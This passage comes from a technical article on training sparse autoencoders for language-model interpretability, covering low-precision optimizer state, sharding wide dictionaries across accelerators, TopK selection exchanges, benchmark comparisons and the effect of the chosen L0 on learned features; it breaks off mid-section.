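| 8-bit with stochastic rounding | 86.3 |

The 8-bit runs ended closer to the target only because their thresholds had not risen as far as the loss required. The training loss did not show the difference. Stochastic rounding didn't help either.

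To find the cause, chanind-goodfire measured how far each update moved the thresholds. The average movement was 1.04 times the learning rate with 32-bit averages but only 0.078 times with 8-bit averages, about 13 times smaller, because rounding had removed most of the update. In a shorter run, keeping 32-bit averages for the thresholds alone gave an L0 of 27, compared with 20 for full precision and 331 when all the averages were 8-bit. This explanation rests on a single seed and a reduced training budget. Keeping the thresholds' averages in 32-bit is still worthwhile, since they take only 8 MiB for a million thresholds.

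### A million latents on one GPU

At 262,144 latents, where full precision still fits on an H100, 16-bit weights with 8-bit optimizer state reduced memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and made each step 1.4 times faster. With recomputation added, the same settings can train an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on one H100. In a 200-step run with Gemma 2 2B loaded on the same GPU to produce activations, memory peaked at 56.5 GiB and each step took 0.78 seconds. Full precision with recomputation needs about as much memory for half as many latents.

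Memory use depends on both the chosen bit width and whether the code converts values to higher precision along the way. In the first attempts, all eleven recipes ran out of memory at the same width. The code kept a few small quantities, such as biases, in 32-bit precision for safety, and combining them with the large table of pre-activations converted the whole table to 32 bits. Converting the small quantities to the table's precision before combining them halved peak memory. The 4-bit optimizer state still has a similar problem. At a million latents it needs 77.3 GiB, compared with 45.5 GiB for the 8-bit state, because the optimizer library expands both averages to 32 bits during every update.

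Gemma 2 2B's activation vector has 2,304 numbers, so this SAE has 4.8 billion parameters, compared with 8.6 billion in the worked example. Using 16-bit weights and gradients and 8-bit optimizer state would reduce the worked example's memory from 128 GiB to about 48 GiB.

The million-latent SAE was trained for only 200 steps, on fewer than a million tokens, so nobody has measured its quality. The study's quality tests stop at 524,288 latents and give some reason for caution about larger widths. In SAEs with an 8-bit state and ordinary rounding, the error on the excluded tokens was 8 times that on ordinary tokens for the smallest dictionary and shortest run, and more than 5,000 times for one of the largest. The ratio also rose in full precision, from 2.8 to 17, as the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents, so low precision isn't the only cause. Probing scores stayed flat throughout.

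Even if the SAE fits on one GPU, training is slow. At 0.78 seconds per step, a billion tokens take a little over two days, and the 40 billion that Gao and colleagues used for their largest SAE would take about three months.

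## Splitting a wide dictionary across accelerators

Low precision lets one GPU hold a million latents, as chanind-goodfire showed, but training on a single GPU is slow. In full precision, the worked example needs 128 GiB, which doesn't fit on an 80 GB accelerator. Using several accelerators solves both problems. A program can divide either the batch or the dictionary among them.

In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a complete copy of the SAE and processes different tokens. With 8 accelerators and a batch of 4,096 tokens, each gets 512 and computes a gradient from them. The accelerators then add their gradients, so every copy of the SAE makes the same update.

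In tensor sharding, each accelerator processes every token but holds only a slice of the dictionary. In the worked example, each slice contains the encoder directions, biases and decoder directions for 131,072 latents. Lieberum and colleagues call this Megatron sharding, after a system that split the layers of language models in a similar way.

Both methods rely on two standard exchanges. An all-reduce adds up arrays from all the accelerators and gives each accelerator the total. An all-gather gives each accelerator a copy of every other accelerator's array.

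### One sharded training step

A tensor-sharded step goes as follows in the worked example:

1. Every accelerator receives all 4,096 activation vectors (64 MiB).
2. It subtracts b_pre and multiplies by its slice of the encoder, which gives 131,072 pre-activations per token, or 2 GiB in total.
3. The activation function determines which latents are active. TopK and BatchTopK require an exchange here.
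4. Each accelerator adds up the decoder directions of its own active latents. With 64 active latents per token, a slice contains eight of them on average.
5. An all-reduce adds the eight partial reconstructions together, and the program adds b_pre once to the total.
6. Every accelerator subtracts the input from the reconstruction, which gives it the whole of G.
7. Each accelerator computes the gradients for its own latents and updates them.

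The accelerators exchange almost nothing after the fifth step, because each one already has the values used to compute its latents' gradients. A latent's decoder gradient depends on its own activations and on G, and its encoder gradient depends on D and the inputs.

Splitting a language model's layer this way requires a second all-reduce in the backward pass to produce the gradient for the layer's input. SAE training doesn't need that gradient because it leaves the language model unchanged. The one exception is b_pre, because part of its gradient is a sum over all latents, so the accelerators have to add up one vector of 4,096 numbers.

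Rescaling decoder columns to length one also stays local, because each column is entirely on one accelerator. Gradient clipping, which shrinks all the gradients when their combined length exceeds a limit, requires little communication because each accelerator can contribute its part of that length as a single number. Gao and colleagues needed clipping on GPT-4 to keep training stable at higher learning rates.

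AuxK, the auxiliary loss for dead latents, adds communication because the accelerators also have to sum a second reconstruction, which is as large as the first.

### How much data each method moves

With data parallelism, the accelerators have to sum a gradient for every parameter. That is 2nd + n + d values, or 8.6 billion in the worked example (32 GiB). With tensor sharding, they sum the reconstructions, which have Bd values, or about 17 million (64 MiB). Ignoring the biases, the ratio is

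2nd / (Bd) = 2n / B = 512

A larger dictionary increases only the size of the gradient sum, and a larger batch increases only the size of the reconstruction sum. In this example, data parallelism would move less data only if the batch exceeded 2 million tokens.

A common way to do an all-reduce is to pass pieces of the array around a ring. Each of S accelerators then sends 2(S − 1)/S times the array's size, or 1.75 times with eight accelerators. The times below assume each accelerator can send 450 gigabytes a second, roughly what an H100 can send to other H100s in the same server.

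| Per accelerator | Data parallelism | Tensor sharding |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 512 | 4,096 |
| Latents | 1,048,576 | 131,072 |
| Weights, gradients and Adam's averages | 128 GiB | 16 GiB |
| Pre-activations | 2 GiB | 2 GiB |
| Data sent for the sum | 56 GiB | 112 MiB |
| Time for the sum | 134 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Encoder forward | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Adam update | 80 ms | 10 ms |

Data parallelism and tensor sharding both divide the encoder's arithmetic by eight, but only tensor sharding also divides the optimizer's work and memory. Given the earlier estimates for selection and the sparse kernels, a full step takes about 324 milliseconds on one accelerator with enough memory. Eight accelerators would reduce this to about 260 milliseconds with data parallelism and about 41 with tensor sharding, not counting the exchange for selection.

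Data parallelism could send less by skipping gradients that are zero. An accelerator's 512 tokens activate at most 32,768 different latents, and the gradients for those latents' directions take at most 1 GiB. Each accelerator would still receive up to 7 GiB from the others, 64 times what it sends with tensor sharding. It would also have to store and update the whole SAE.

A program can combine the two methods, as Gao and colleagues did. For example, eight accelerators can hold two copies of the SAE, each split into four slices. Each copy processes half the batch, so its four accelerators sum 32 MiB of partial reconstructions. Each pair of accelerators that holds the same slice then sums 8 GiB of gradients. Adding more copies makes the reconstruction sums smaller, and adding more slices makes the gradient sums smaller.

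### Why methods for deep networks fit badly

Pipeline parallelism, which divides a network by layers, can use only two of the eight accelerators, because an SAE has only an encoder and a decoder. Those two would have unequal loads, because the encoder's forward pass accounts for most of the arithmetic once the decoder is sparse. In the worked example, the accelerator with the encoder would also run out of memory. It would need 64 GiB for weights, gradients and Adam's averages, plus 16 GiB for the pre-activations, for a total slightly above an H100's 80 GB.

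Fully sharded data parallelism reduces the memory for weights and optimizer state, but each accelerator has to collect the missing slices of a layer before using it. In the worked example, each accelerator receives 28 GiB of encoder and decoder weights, then exchanges another 28 GiB to sum the gradients. The total is 56 GiB, the same as in ordinary data parallelism. It is higher if the program discards the weights after the forward pass and collects them again for the backward pass.

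A deep network needs only one or two complete layers in memory at a time, each a small share of the model, whereas one complete layer of an SAE is half of all its weights. Gao and colleagues overlapped computation with both the copying of data to the accelerators and the data-parallel exchange for the encoder, but this gave only a small improvement.

### What each activation function adds

Tensor sharding spreads each token's pre-activations across all the accelerators, so they must exchange data to find the token's TopK. Data parallelism avoids this exchange because each accelerator has all the pre-activations for its tokens.

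| Activation function | Exchange for selection under tensor sharding |
|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | None |
| JumpReLU | None |
| TopK | The kth largest pre-activation of each token |
| BatchTopK | The kB-th largest pre-activation of the batch |

ReLU and JumpReLU compare each pre-activation with a threshold that the accelerator already has, so applying them requires no communication. JumpReLU's loss can still require a small exchange, because the target penalties described earlier depend on how far each token's L0 is from the target, and each accelerator can count only the active latents in its own shard. Summing these counts across accelerators for 4,096 tokens moves an array of only 16 KiB.

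For TopK, each accelerator can find the k largest pre-activations for each token in its slice of the dictionary and share their values with the others through an all-gather. Each accelerator then finds the kth largest gathered value for each token and keeps its own candidates that are at least as large. The latent indices don't have to be exchanged, because each accelerator already has the indices for its own candidates.

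Suppose two accelerators split the six latents from the earlier example, which has three tokens and k = 2. Accelerator 1 holds latents 1 to 3, and accelerator 2 holds latents 4 to 6. For token A, accelerator 1 sends 0.9 and 0.3, and accelerator 2 sends 0.2 and 0.0. The second largest of these four values is 0.3, so accelerator 1 keeps both of its candidates and accelerator 2 keeps neither.

BatchTopK needs only one threshold for the whole batch. The accelerators could find it by exchanging their largest values or by searching. In a search, each accelerator counts how many of its values exceed a trial threshold, and an all-reduce adds up the counts. The program then raises or lowers the threshold and repeats. About 30 rounds are enough for 32-bit numbers. In each round, an accelerator contributes only one count but must scan all its pre-activations again.

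If a program splits the batch as well, BatchTopK also has to compare values from tokens on different accelerators. The program can avoid this by selecting kB/8 values within each group of 512 tokens, but it then compares values only within each group.

### The capacity factor

A token's k largest values may all be on the same accelerator, so an exact TopK exchange requires every accelerator to send k candidates per token. In the worked example, all the candidates together take only 8 MiB, but the total grows with the number of accelerators. With 512 accelerators, k = 64 and a batch of 131,072 tokens, every accelerator would receive 16 GiB of candidates.

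Gao and colleagues reduced this with a capacity factor of 2. If winners were spread evenly, each accelerator would have k/S of them, and it sends twice that many candidates:

2k / S = 2 × 64 / 8 = 16

The accelerators in the worked example therefore send 16 candidates per token instead of 64. The total is 2k candidates per token, however many accelerators there are. Gao and colleagues thought that further savings were possible but would require changes to NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

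Under the limit, an accelerator that holds more than 16 of a token's 64 winners sends only the 16 strongest. A weaker latent from another accelerator replaces each dropped winner, so the token still has 64 active latents.

How often this happens depends heavily on the number of accelerators. The next table gives the expected losses for k = 64, assuming each winner is equally likely to be on any accelerator.

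| Accelerators | Average winners on each | Candidates from each | Winners dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 0.7% |
| 32 | 2 | 4 | 3.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 128 | 0.5 | 1 | 21% |

A factor of 2 is much safer with a few large slices than with many small ones. With eight accelerators, only about 1.4% of tokens lose a winner, but with 128, each accelerator can send only one candidate per token, so it drops a winner whenever it has two or more.

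With more than 128 accelerators, 2k/S falls below one. Gao and colleagues give no rule for this case in their description of the exchange. Each accelerator could still send one candidate, which with 512 accelerators amounts to a capacity factor of 8 and reduces the loss to about 6%. With a capacity factor of 2, k would have to be at least 256 for each of the 512 accelerators to send one candidate.

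Losing some winners may do little harm. McDougall and colleagues tried an approximate TopK routine that lets the user set the average share of true winners it finds, and they report that settings from 75% to 97.5% worked well. A 21% loss leaves 79% of the winners, which is within that range, though the researchers weren't testing a capacity limit.

BatchTopK is less sensitive to such a limit because it pools the whole batch. In the worked example, an accelerator has 32,768 winners on average and could send 65,536 candidates with a capacity factor of 2. By chance, the number of winners would vary between accelerators by a few hundred. Even a latent active on half of all tokens adds only about 2,000 to its accelerator's count.

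### Selection without an exchange

McDougall and colleagues tried a simpler method with TopK and BatchTopK, in which each accelerator independently selects a fixed number of active entries. For an SAE on a single layer, that number is k/S latents per token with TopK and kB/S entries per batch with BatchTopK. The accelerators don't exchange any data to make the selection. Every slice has the same number of active entries, which suits Google's JAX software because it compiles programs for arrays of known size.

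In the small example, k/S is 1 for TopK, so each accelerator keeps its largest value for every token. This gives the right answer for tokens B and C, but for token A, accelerator 1 drops 0.3 and accelerator 2 keeps 0.2 instead. With BatchTopK, each accelerator keeps its three largest values across the batch, which are 2.1, 1.8 and 0.9 on accelerator 1 and 1.6, 1.2 and 0.7 on accelerator 2. These are the same six values that BatchTopK selects without sharding.

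The drawback is that latents on different accelerators never compete, so an accelerator with many strong latents has to drop some of them while another fills its quota with weak ones. If this does too much damage, McDougall and colleagues suggest sending every accelerator the global list of selected latents and having it ignore those outside its slice. This restores competition but multiplies the number of memory lookups by S, and such lookups are slow in JAX.

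The order of the latents can also matter. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, which trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest. In their SAEs, early latents were active much more often than later ones. If each accelerator held a contiguous slice of such a dictionary, the first accelerator would get the most frequently active latents but no larger quota. Assigning latents to the accelerators in turn would spread the frequently active ones more evenly.

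### OpenAI's 512 slices

Gao and colleagues divided the dictionary of their 16-million-latent SAE into 512 slices of about 32,000 latents each. They used batches of 131,072 tokens in most of their experiments, while earlier projects typically used 2,048 or 4,096.

They describe large batches as very important for reducing the overhead of parallel training. Any gradient sum between copies of the SAE is the same size however many tokens the batch has, so making the batch 32 times as large cuts this communication per token to 1/32. The optimizer's updates per token fall by the same factor. Large batches don't reduce the amount of reconstruction data per token, but they require fewer separate exchanges, each of which has a fixed delay.

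A large batch can make training less efficient because the SAE gets fewer updates for the same number of tokens. Gao and colleagues found that batch size substantially affected the error reached with a fixed amount of compute. When they trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to convergence, different batch sizes gave almost the same error, as long as they adjusted the other settings.

The weights alone don't require so many slices. OpenAI hasn't published the length of GPT-4's activation vectors, but if each had 4,096 numbers, as in the worked example, the SAE's weights, gradients and Adam averages would take 2 TiB, or 4 GiB per accelerator when split 512 ways. If each accelerator processed the whole batch at once, the pre-activations for 131,072 tokens and 32,768 latents would take another 16 GiB on each.

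Communication limits how thin the slices can usefully be. Halving a slice halves the accelerator's arithmetic but leaves the reconstruction sum the same size. With F for operations per second and W for the bytes per second that an accelerator can send, the encoder's forward pass takes as long as the reconstruction sum when

n/S = 4F / W

This formula assumes many accelerators and four-byte numbers. With F at 400 trillion and W at 450 billion, the break-even point is about 3,600 latents per accelerator. Between servers, a fast link might carry 50 billion bytes a second, which raises the break-even point to 32,000. At that speed, a slice as large as OpenAI's would take about as long to sum the reconstructions as to run the encoder. Larger batches don't change the break-even point, because the batch size cancels out of the formula. Sending the reconstructions as 16-bit numbers would halve it.

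### Gemma Scope's rule for choosing

Lieberum and colleagues trained most of the original Gemma Scope SAEs on 8 TPUv3 chips and some others, especially the widest, on 4 or 16 TPUv5p chips. They used as much data parallelism as possible for SAEs with 16,384 latents and as much tensor sharding as possible for wider ones.

The difference comes from the time it takes to copy activations from the host computer to the chips. With tensor sharding, every chip needs the whole batch. For Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token, a batch of 4,096 tokens takes 56 MiB. With data parallelism, the batch is split across the chips, so each of eight chips needs only 7 MiB.

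With a wide SAE, the program has time to copy the next batch during the update. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight TPUv3 chips. An SAE with 16,384 latents needs an eighth of the arithmetic, so its update might take about 6 milliseconds. With tensor sharding, every chip would then have to receive about 10 gigabytes a second to keep up. Splitting the batch lowers this to about 1.3 gigabytes a second. The gradient sum is also small for such a narrow SAE, at 448 MiB.

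Lieberum and colleagues recommend splitting the batch just enough that copying takes slightly less time than the update. Splitting it further enlarges the gradient sum without speeding up the step. Tensor sharding also makes better use of each chip's memory bandwidth, because a chip that processes the whole batch uses each weight it loads for 4,096 tokens instead of 512.

The 45-millisecond step used about 50.8% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. A TPUv3 can perform about 123 trillion operations a second, so at that utilization eight of them would have done about 22 trillion operations during the step. Six dense products with Gemma 2 9B's residual stream take 23 trillion, so the step was probably dense throughout. At this speed, a run of 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

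McDougall and colleagues kept the same sharding for the single-layer SAEs in Gemma Scope 2.

### Placing the language model

A project that generates activations during SAE training also has to fit the language model on the accelerators. It can shard the SAE but keep a complete copy of the language model on each accelerator. Each copy processes different text, and an all-gather then gives every accelerator the full batch of activations for the sharded SAE.

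In the worked example, Llama-3.1 8B takes about 15 GiB of each accelerator's memory at 16 bits per weight. The accelerator's slice of the SAE takes another 16 GiB and the pre-activations take 2 GiB, so less than half of the memory is used. At 400 trillion operations a second, running the language model on 512 tokens takes about 20 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 41 milliseconds for the SAE's step. The all-gather moves about half as much data as summing the reconstructions does, so mixing the methods adds little communication.

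The research group OpenMOSS publishes an open library for training SAEs and related models. Its documentation, *Models*, describes a base class that can shard a dictionary over a device mesh, PyTorch's term for accelerators arranged in a grid. When loading a model from a safetensors file, each process reads only its own slice of each matrix, so no accelerator has to hold the whole dictionary.

Saving can take more memory than loading. For ordinary file formats, the OpenMOSS code first reassembles each complete matrix on the accelerators. In the worked example, this would take up to 32 GiB on each accelerator, twice as much as the accelerator's slice and optimizer state together. The library also supports PyTorch's distributed checkpoint format, which can store the slices separately.

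### Models that span several layers

Sharding becomes more important for cross-layer transcoders because each latent reads from one layer but writes to that layer and all later ones. It therefore has one encoder direction and a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. For L layers, there are L encoder matrices and L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices.

If each of Llama-3.1 8B's 32 layers gets 32,768 latents, the total is 1,048,576, as in the worked example. The 32 encoder matrices then have 4.3 billion weights, and the 528 decoder matrices have 71 billion. The transcoder's weights, gradients and Adam's averages take about 1.1 TiB, almost nine times as much as the SAE's. They would nearly fill the memory of 16 H100s before any pre-activations are stored.

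Doubling the number of layers, with the same number of latents in each, would double the encoder matrices to 64 but raise the decoder matrices to 2,080. McDougall and colleagues point out that both the parameters and the arithmetic of a dense program therefore grow with the square of the number of layers. With sparse kernels, the arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, because the dense encoders then account for most of it. Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights across many devices and split the batch as little as possible.

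Splitting the dictionary requires less communication than data parallelism in the 32-layer example. The accelerators sum the reconstructions for all layers, which total 2 GiB for 4,096 tokens, whereas data parallelism would require them to sum 280 GiB of gradients.

McDougall and colleagues split the latents in every layer equally across the accelerators. Latents in the first layer have 32 decoder directions and those in the last have only one, so giving each accelerator a few complete layers would divide the work very unevenly.

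Placing latents from every layer on each accelerator also works better with fixed quotas, because BatchTopK can then divide each accelerator's quota freely among the layers. If each accelerator held complete layers, equal quotas would fix the number of active latents in each group of layers, but McDougall and colleagues found that this number should rise through the network and drop near the end. Their formula for TopK still fixes the number for each layer. It gives every layer on every accelerator k/(LS) latents per token, which is less than one for k = 150 active latents in total, L = 26 layers and S = 8 accelerators.

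The Gemma Scope 2 paper isn't entirely clear about which of its models used sparse kernels. Its introduction presents the kernels as part of the solution for multi-layer models, but an appendix describes them as an experiment and says the release contains only JumpReLU SAEs. Both could be true, because the appendix also says that McDougall and colleagues typically trained multi-layer models with BatchTopK and then converted them to JumpReLU.

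Even with sharding and sparse kernels, they found that multi-layer models took much more computing resources to train than single-layer ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained crosscoders on four layers of each of the five model sizes. A crosscoder works like an SAE for several layers at once. In this version, each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and the later ones in the set. Four layers need 10 decoder matrices, compared with 351 for a cross-layer transcoder covering all 26 layers of the 1-billion-parameter model.

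McDougall and colleagues also moved part of the training to single-layer models, which train faster and are easier to parallelize. They built each multi-layer model from latents of trained single-layer ones. Starting with the earliest layer, they took latents from the beginning of each dictionary and, for each latent taken, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. The resulting model had too many active latents, so they lowered its target L0 over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that much of the learning had happened during single-layer training.

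The transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base in 2026 is much larger. Storing its 94 billion weights, their gradients and Adam's averages in full precision would take about 1.4 TiB. Splitting this evenly over the 128 GPUs in their timing tests would put about 11 GiB on each, less than each GPU holds when the worked example is split across eight.

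## How the designs compare on cost, reconstruction and feature quality

The table below compares the four main designs. Its figures are for the worked example, with about a million latents, batches of 4,096 tokens and 64 active latents per token.

| | L1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets L0 | λ, indirectly | k, on every token | k, on average | λ or a target L0 |
| Runs needed to reach a given L0 | Several | One | One | Several with λ, usually one with a target |
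| Selection | Comparison with zero | Ranking within each token | Ranking across the batch, about 130 ms with PyTorch's standard routine | Comparison with a threshold |
| Sparse buffer | About 16 GiB early in training, 2 MiB once L0 is 64 | 2 MiB | 2 to 3 MiB | As for L1, plus a list of latents near their thresholds |
| Exchange between accelerators for selection | None | Candidate values for every token | One threshold for the batch | None |
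| Extra hyperparameters | Warm-up for λ | Size and weight of the auxiliary loss | Same as TopK | Bandwidth, starting threshold, warm-up for λ |
| Inference | L0 varies, and a program can check one latent alone | Exactly k latents, found by ranking them all | One fixed threshold, with L0 close to k | One threshold per latent, and L0 varies |

No design uses the least compute in every row. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs avoid ranking activations, while TopK and BatchTopK avoid repeated training runs, which usually saves more compute. JumpReLU with a target L0 avoids both, though its L0 can drift and its early training steps gain little from sparse kernels.

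### SAEBench

Most comparisons in earlier sections come from people who developed one of the designs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested seven designs under the same conditions, training more than 200 SAEs with a single library and scoring them on eight metrics. Several of these researchers helped develop designs in the comparison, so they aren't entirely neutral either.

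The seven designs were ReLU with an L1 penalty, p-annealing (which gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to L0), gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000 on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction |
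| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to classify text |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there |
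| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents damages only that class's classifier |

Reconstruction at equal L0 was only a rough guide to results on other metrics. The ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss, and other designs beat them on five of the eight metrics. But the ranking of the newer designs changed from one metric to the next. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka SAEs. In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. P-annealing recovered less loss than gated SAEs but also had less absorption.

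The ReLU SAEs beat the other designs only at classifying text from a single latent, with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. Most of the differences in recovered loss disappear at higher L0. At an L0 between 100 and 500, every design except ReLU and p-annealing performed about equally well on this measure.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 depends on the task. A low L0 often makes latents easier for people to understand, while a high L0 improves reconstruction and RAVEL scores and reduces absorption. They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also caution that Matryoshka's lead on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, possibly because the model is too small to represent the tested concepts well.

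### Noise in the benchmarks

Some of these results rest on metrics that don't work well. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the SAEBench evaluations, including a later version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. He first ran each evaluation five times on one published Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the score was noise. From that variation he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, when each is evaluated once, to distinguish a real difference from noise.

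| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A TPP score of 0.094 is barely larger than the difference needed to tell two SAEs apart. SCR and TPP also failed basic tests. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He then built an SAE that perfectly represents 4,096 of the known true features in synthetic data. This SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. He recommends against using either metric.

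That removes two of Matryoshka's five wins. RAVEL and sparse probing are more reliable, and sparse probing scores rose with the true quality of the synthetic SAEs. Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric because it is meant to detect one specific fault.

Small differences between designs remain hard to measure. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of nested levels, using three random seeds per version. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. To show that a small change to an activation function helps, a researcher therefore has to train each version several times, which uses some of the compute saved by setting L0 directly.

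### Training data and reproducible features

In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, then compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

Reconstruction needed little data. One ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B recovered 99.3% of the loss after training on 5 million activations and 99.5% after 500 million. Most other SAEBench scores changed irregularly as the training data increased, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes beat the reference.

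The features themselves took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the reference SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as having a counterpart if both pairings gave the same partner, and as shared if both cosine similarities were also above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The next table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

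| Activations | ReLU, counterpart | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, counterpart | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

A latent and its counterpart may have little in common. In one low-similarity pair, the latent from the small run responded to the word "average" and nearby mathematics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. In a high-similarity pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives, such as those followed by "than".

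ReLU's lead over BatchTopK in shared latents in this table could be due to a higher L0, so it isn't good evidence for L1. The two smallest values of λ gave ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents an L0 of about 1,290 and 914, while the BatchTopK SAEs used a k of 80 or 160.

The percentages may also be too high for runs that start independently. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both started from the same random weights. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features matched between SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds.

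It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each selected activation once and kept the number of optimization steps fixed. At their batch size of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps and one pass over 500 million takes about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, some of the missing matches may be due to unfinished training.

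The choice of activations mattered as well as the number. Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were far apart from one another, which favoured vectors 19% to 29% longer than average on Gemma 2 2B. Their method gave better automated interpretability than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction.

### A wrong L0 gives wrong features

TopK and BatchTopK let a researcher choose L0 exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a right value, that an SAE trained with a badly chosen L0 learns the wrong features, and that most published SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Researchers usually train SAEs at several values of L0 and plot the error against it, as if any reasonably low value were equally valid.

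Their simplest example has two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions and a strength of one. The SAE may use only one latent per input. The table compares a latent that points exactly along A with one that points along 0.6A + 0.4B, rescaled to length one.

| Features present | Probability | Error with A alone | Error with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.08 |
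| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent describes both features less accurately, but it reconstructs the input better. When A and B occur together, the correct latent captures none of B, while the mixed latent captures most of both. Training minimises reconstruction error, so it moves the latent away from the correct direction.

B never occurs without A in this example, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for TopK. If some inputs contain more than k features, a small change towards a mixture lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum. Their proof assumes perpendicular features and an SAE without biases. The second assumption matters, because the proof implies mixing whenever features occur together, but uncorrelated features didn't mix in their experiments. The bias b_pre probably absorbed their average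 contribution.

The experiments used toy data with known features. In the first experiment, each of five features was present in 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first feature tended to occur with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it sets only the average L0, the SAE mixed some of the first feature into the latents for the other four. This happened even when training started from the correct solution. When the first feature tended to be absent while the others were present, the SAE subtracted some of it from those latents instead.

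A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 present on average. The SAE learned all of them at an L0 of 11 and many of them at 18, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features. When L0 changed during training, an SAE that went from 20 down to 11 learned the right features, but one that went from 2 up to 11 kept many wrong ones. This supports starting TopK training with a large k and lowering it, as Makhzani and Frey did in 2013.

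The result also casts doubt on the usual way of comparing designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with wrong features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right features, so the plot would lead a researcher to reject the correct SAE. Small differences in reconstruction at low L0, such as those between BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU, are therefore weak evidence of which design finds better features.

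### Why a loose L1 coefficient doesn't help

An L1 SAE doesn't find the right L0 by itself. It has no fixed limit on the number of active latents, but the choice of λ still determines how many are active, even if the person choosing it never considers that number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make this point briefly, without training any L1 SAEs.

The runs by Ghosh and colleagues show how arbitrary the resulting L0 can be. Raising λ from 0.012 to 0.015 lowered L0 by 29%, from about 1,290 to 914. At λ = 0.012, L0 was instead about 1,400 after 5 million activations, so it also depended on the length or content of training.

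The L1 penalty also rewards mixing directly. When A and B are both present with strength one, two separate latents have activations that add up to 2, giving a penalty of 2λ. A single latent halfway between A and B needs an activation of only √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. If A and B occur together often enough, L1 favours a combined latent even when there are enough active latents.

JumpReLU may do better. In the experiment with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Anthropic's recipe and found that L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. On a language model, their JumpReLU SAEs were also much better than BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high. They suspect that separate thresholds help because the best L0 differs between latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents in their BatchTopK SAE seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

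### Looking for a suitable L0

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for mixing indirectly. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions overlap. Their measure is the average overlap over all pairs of latents:

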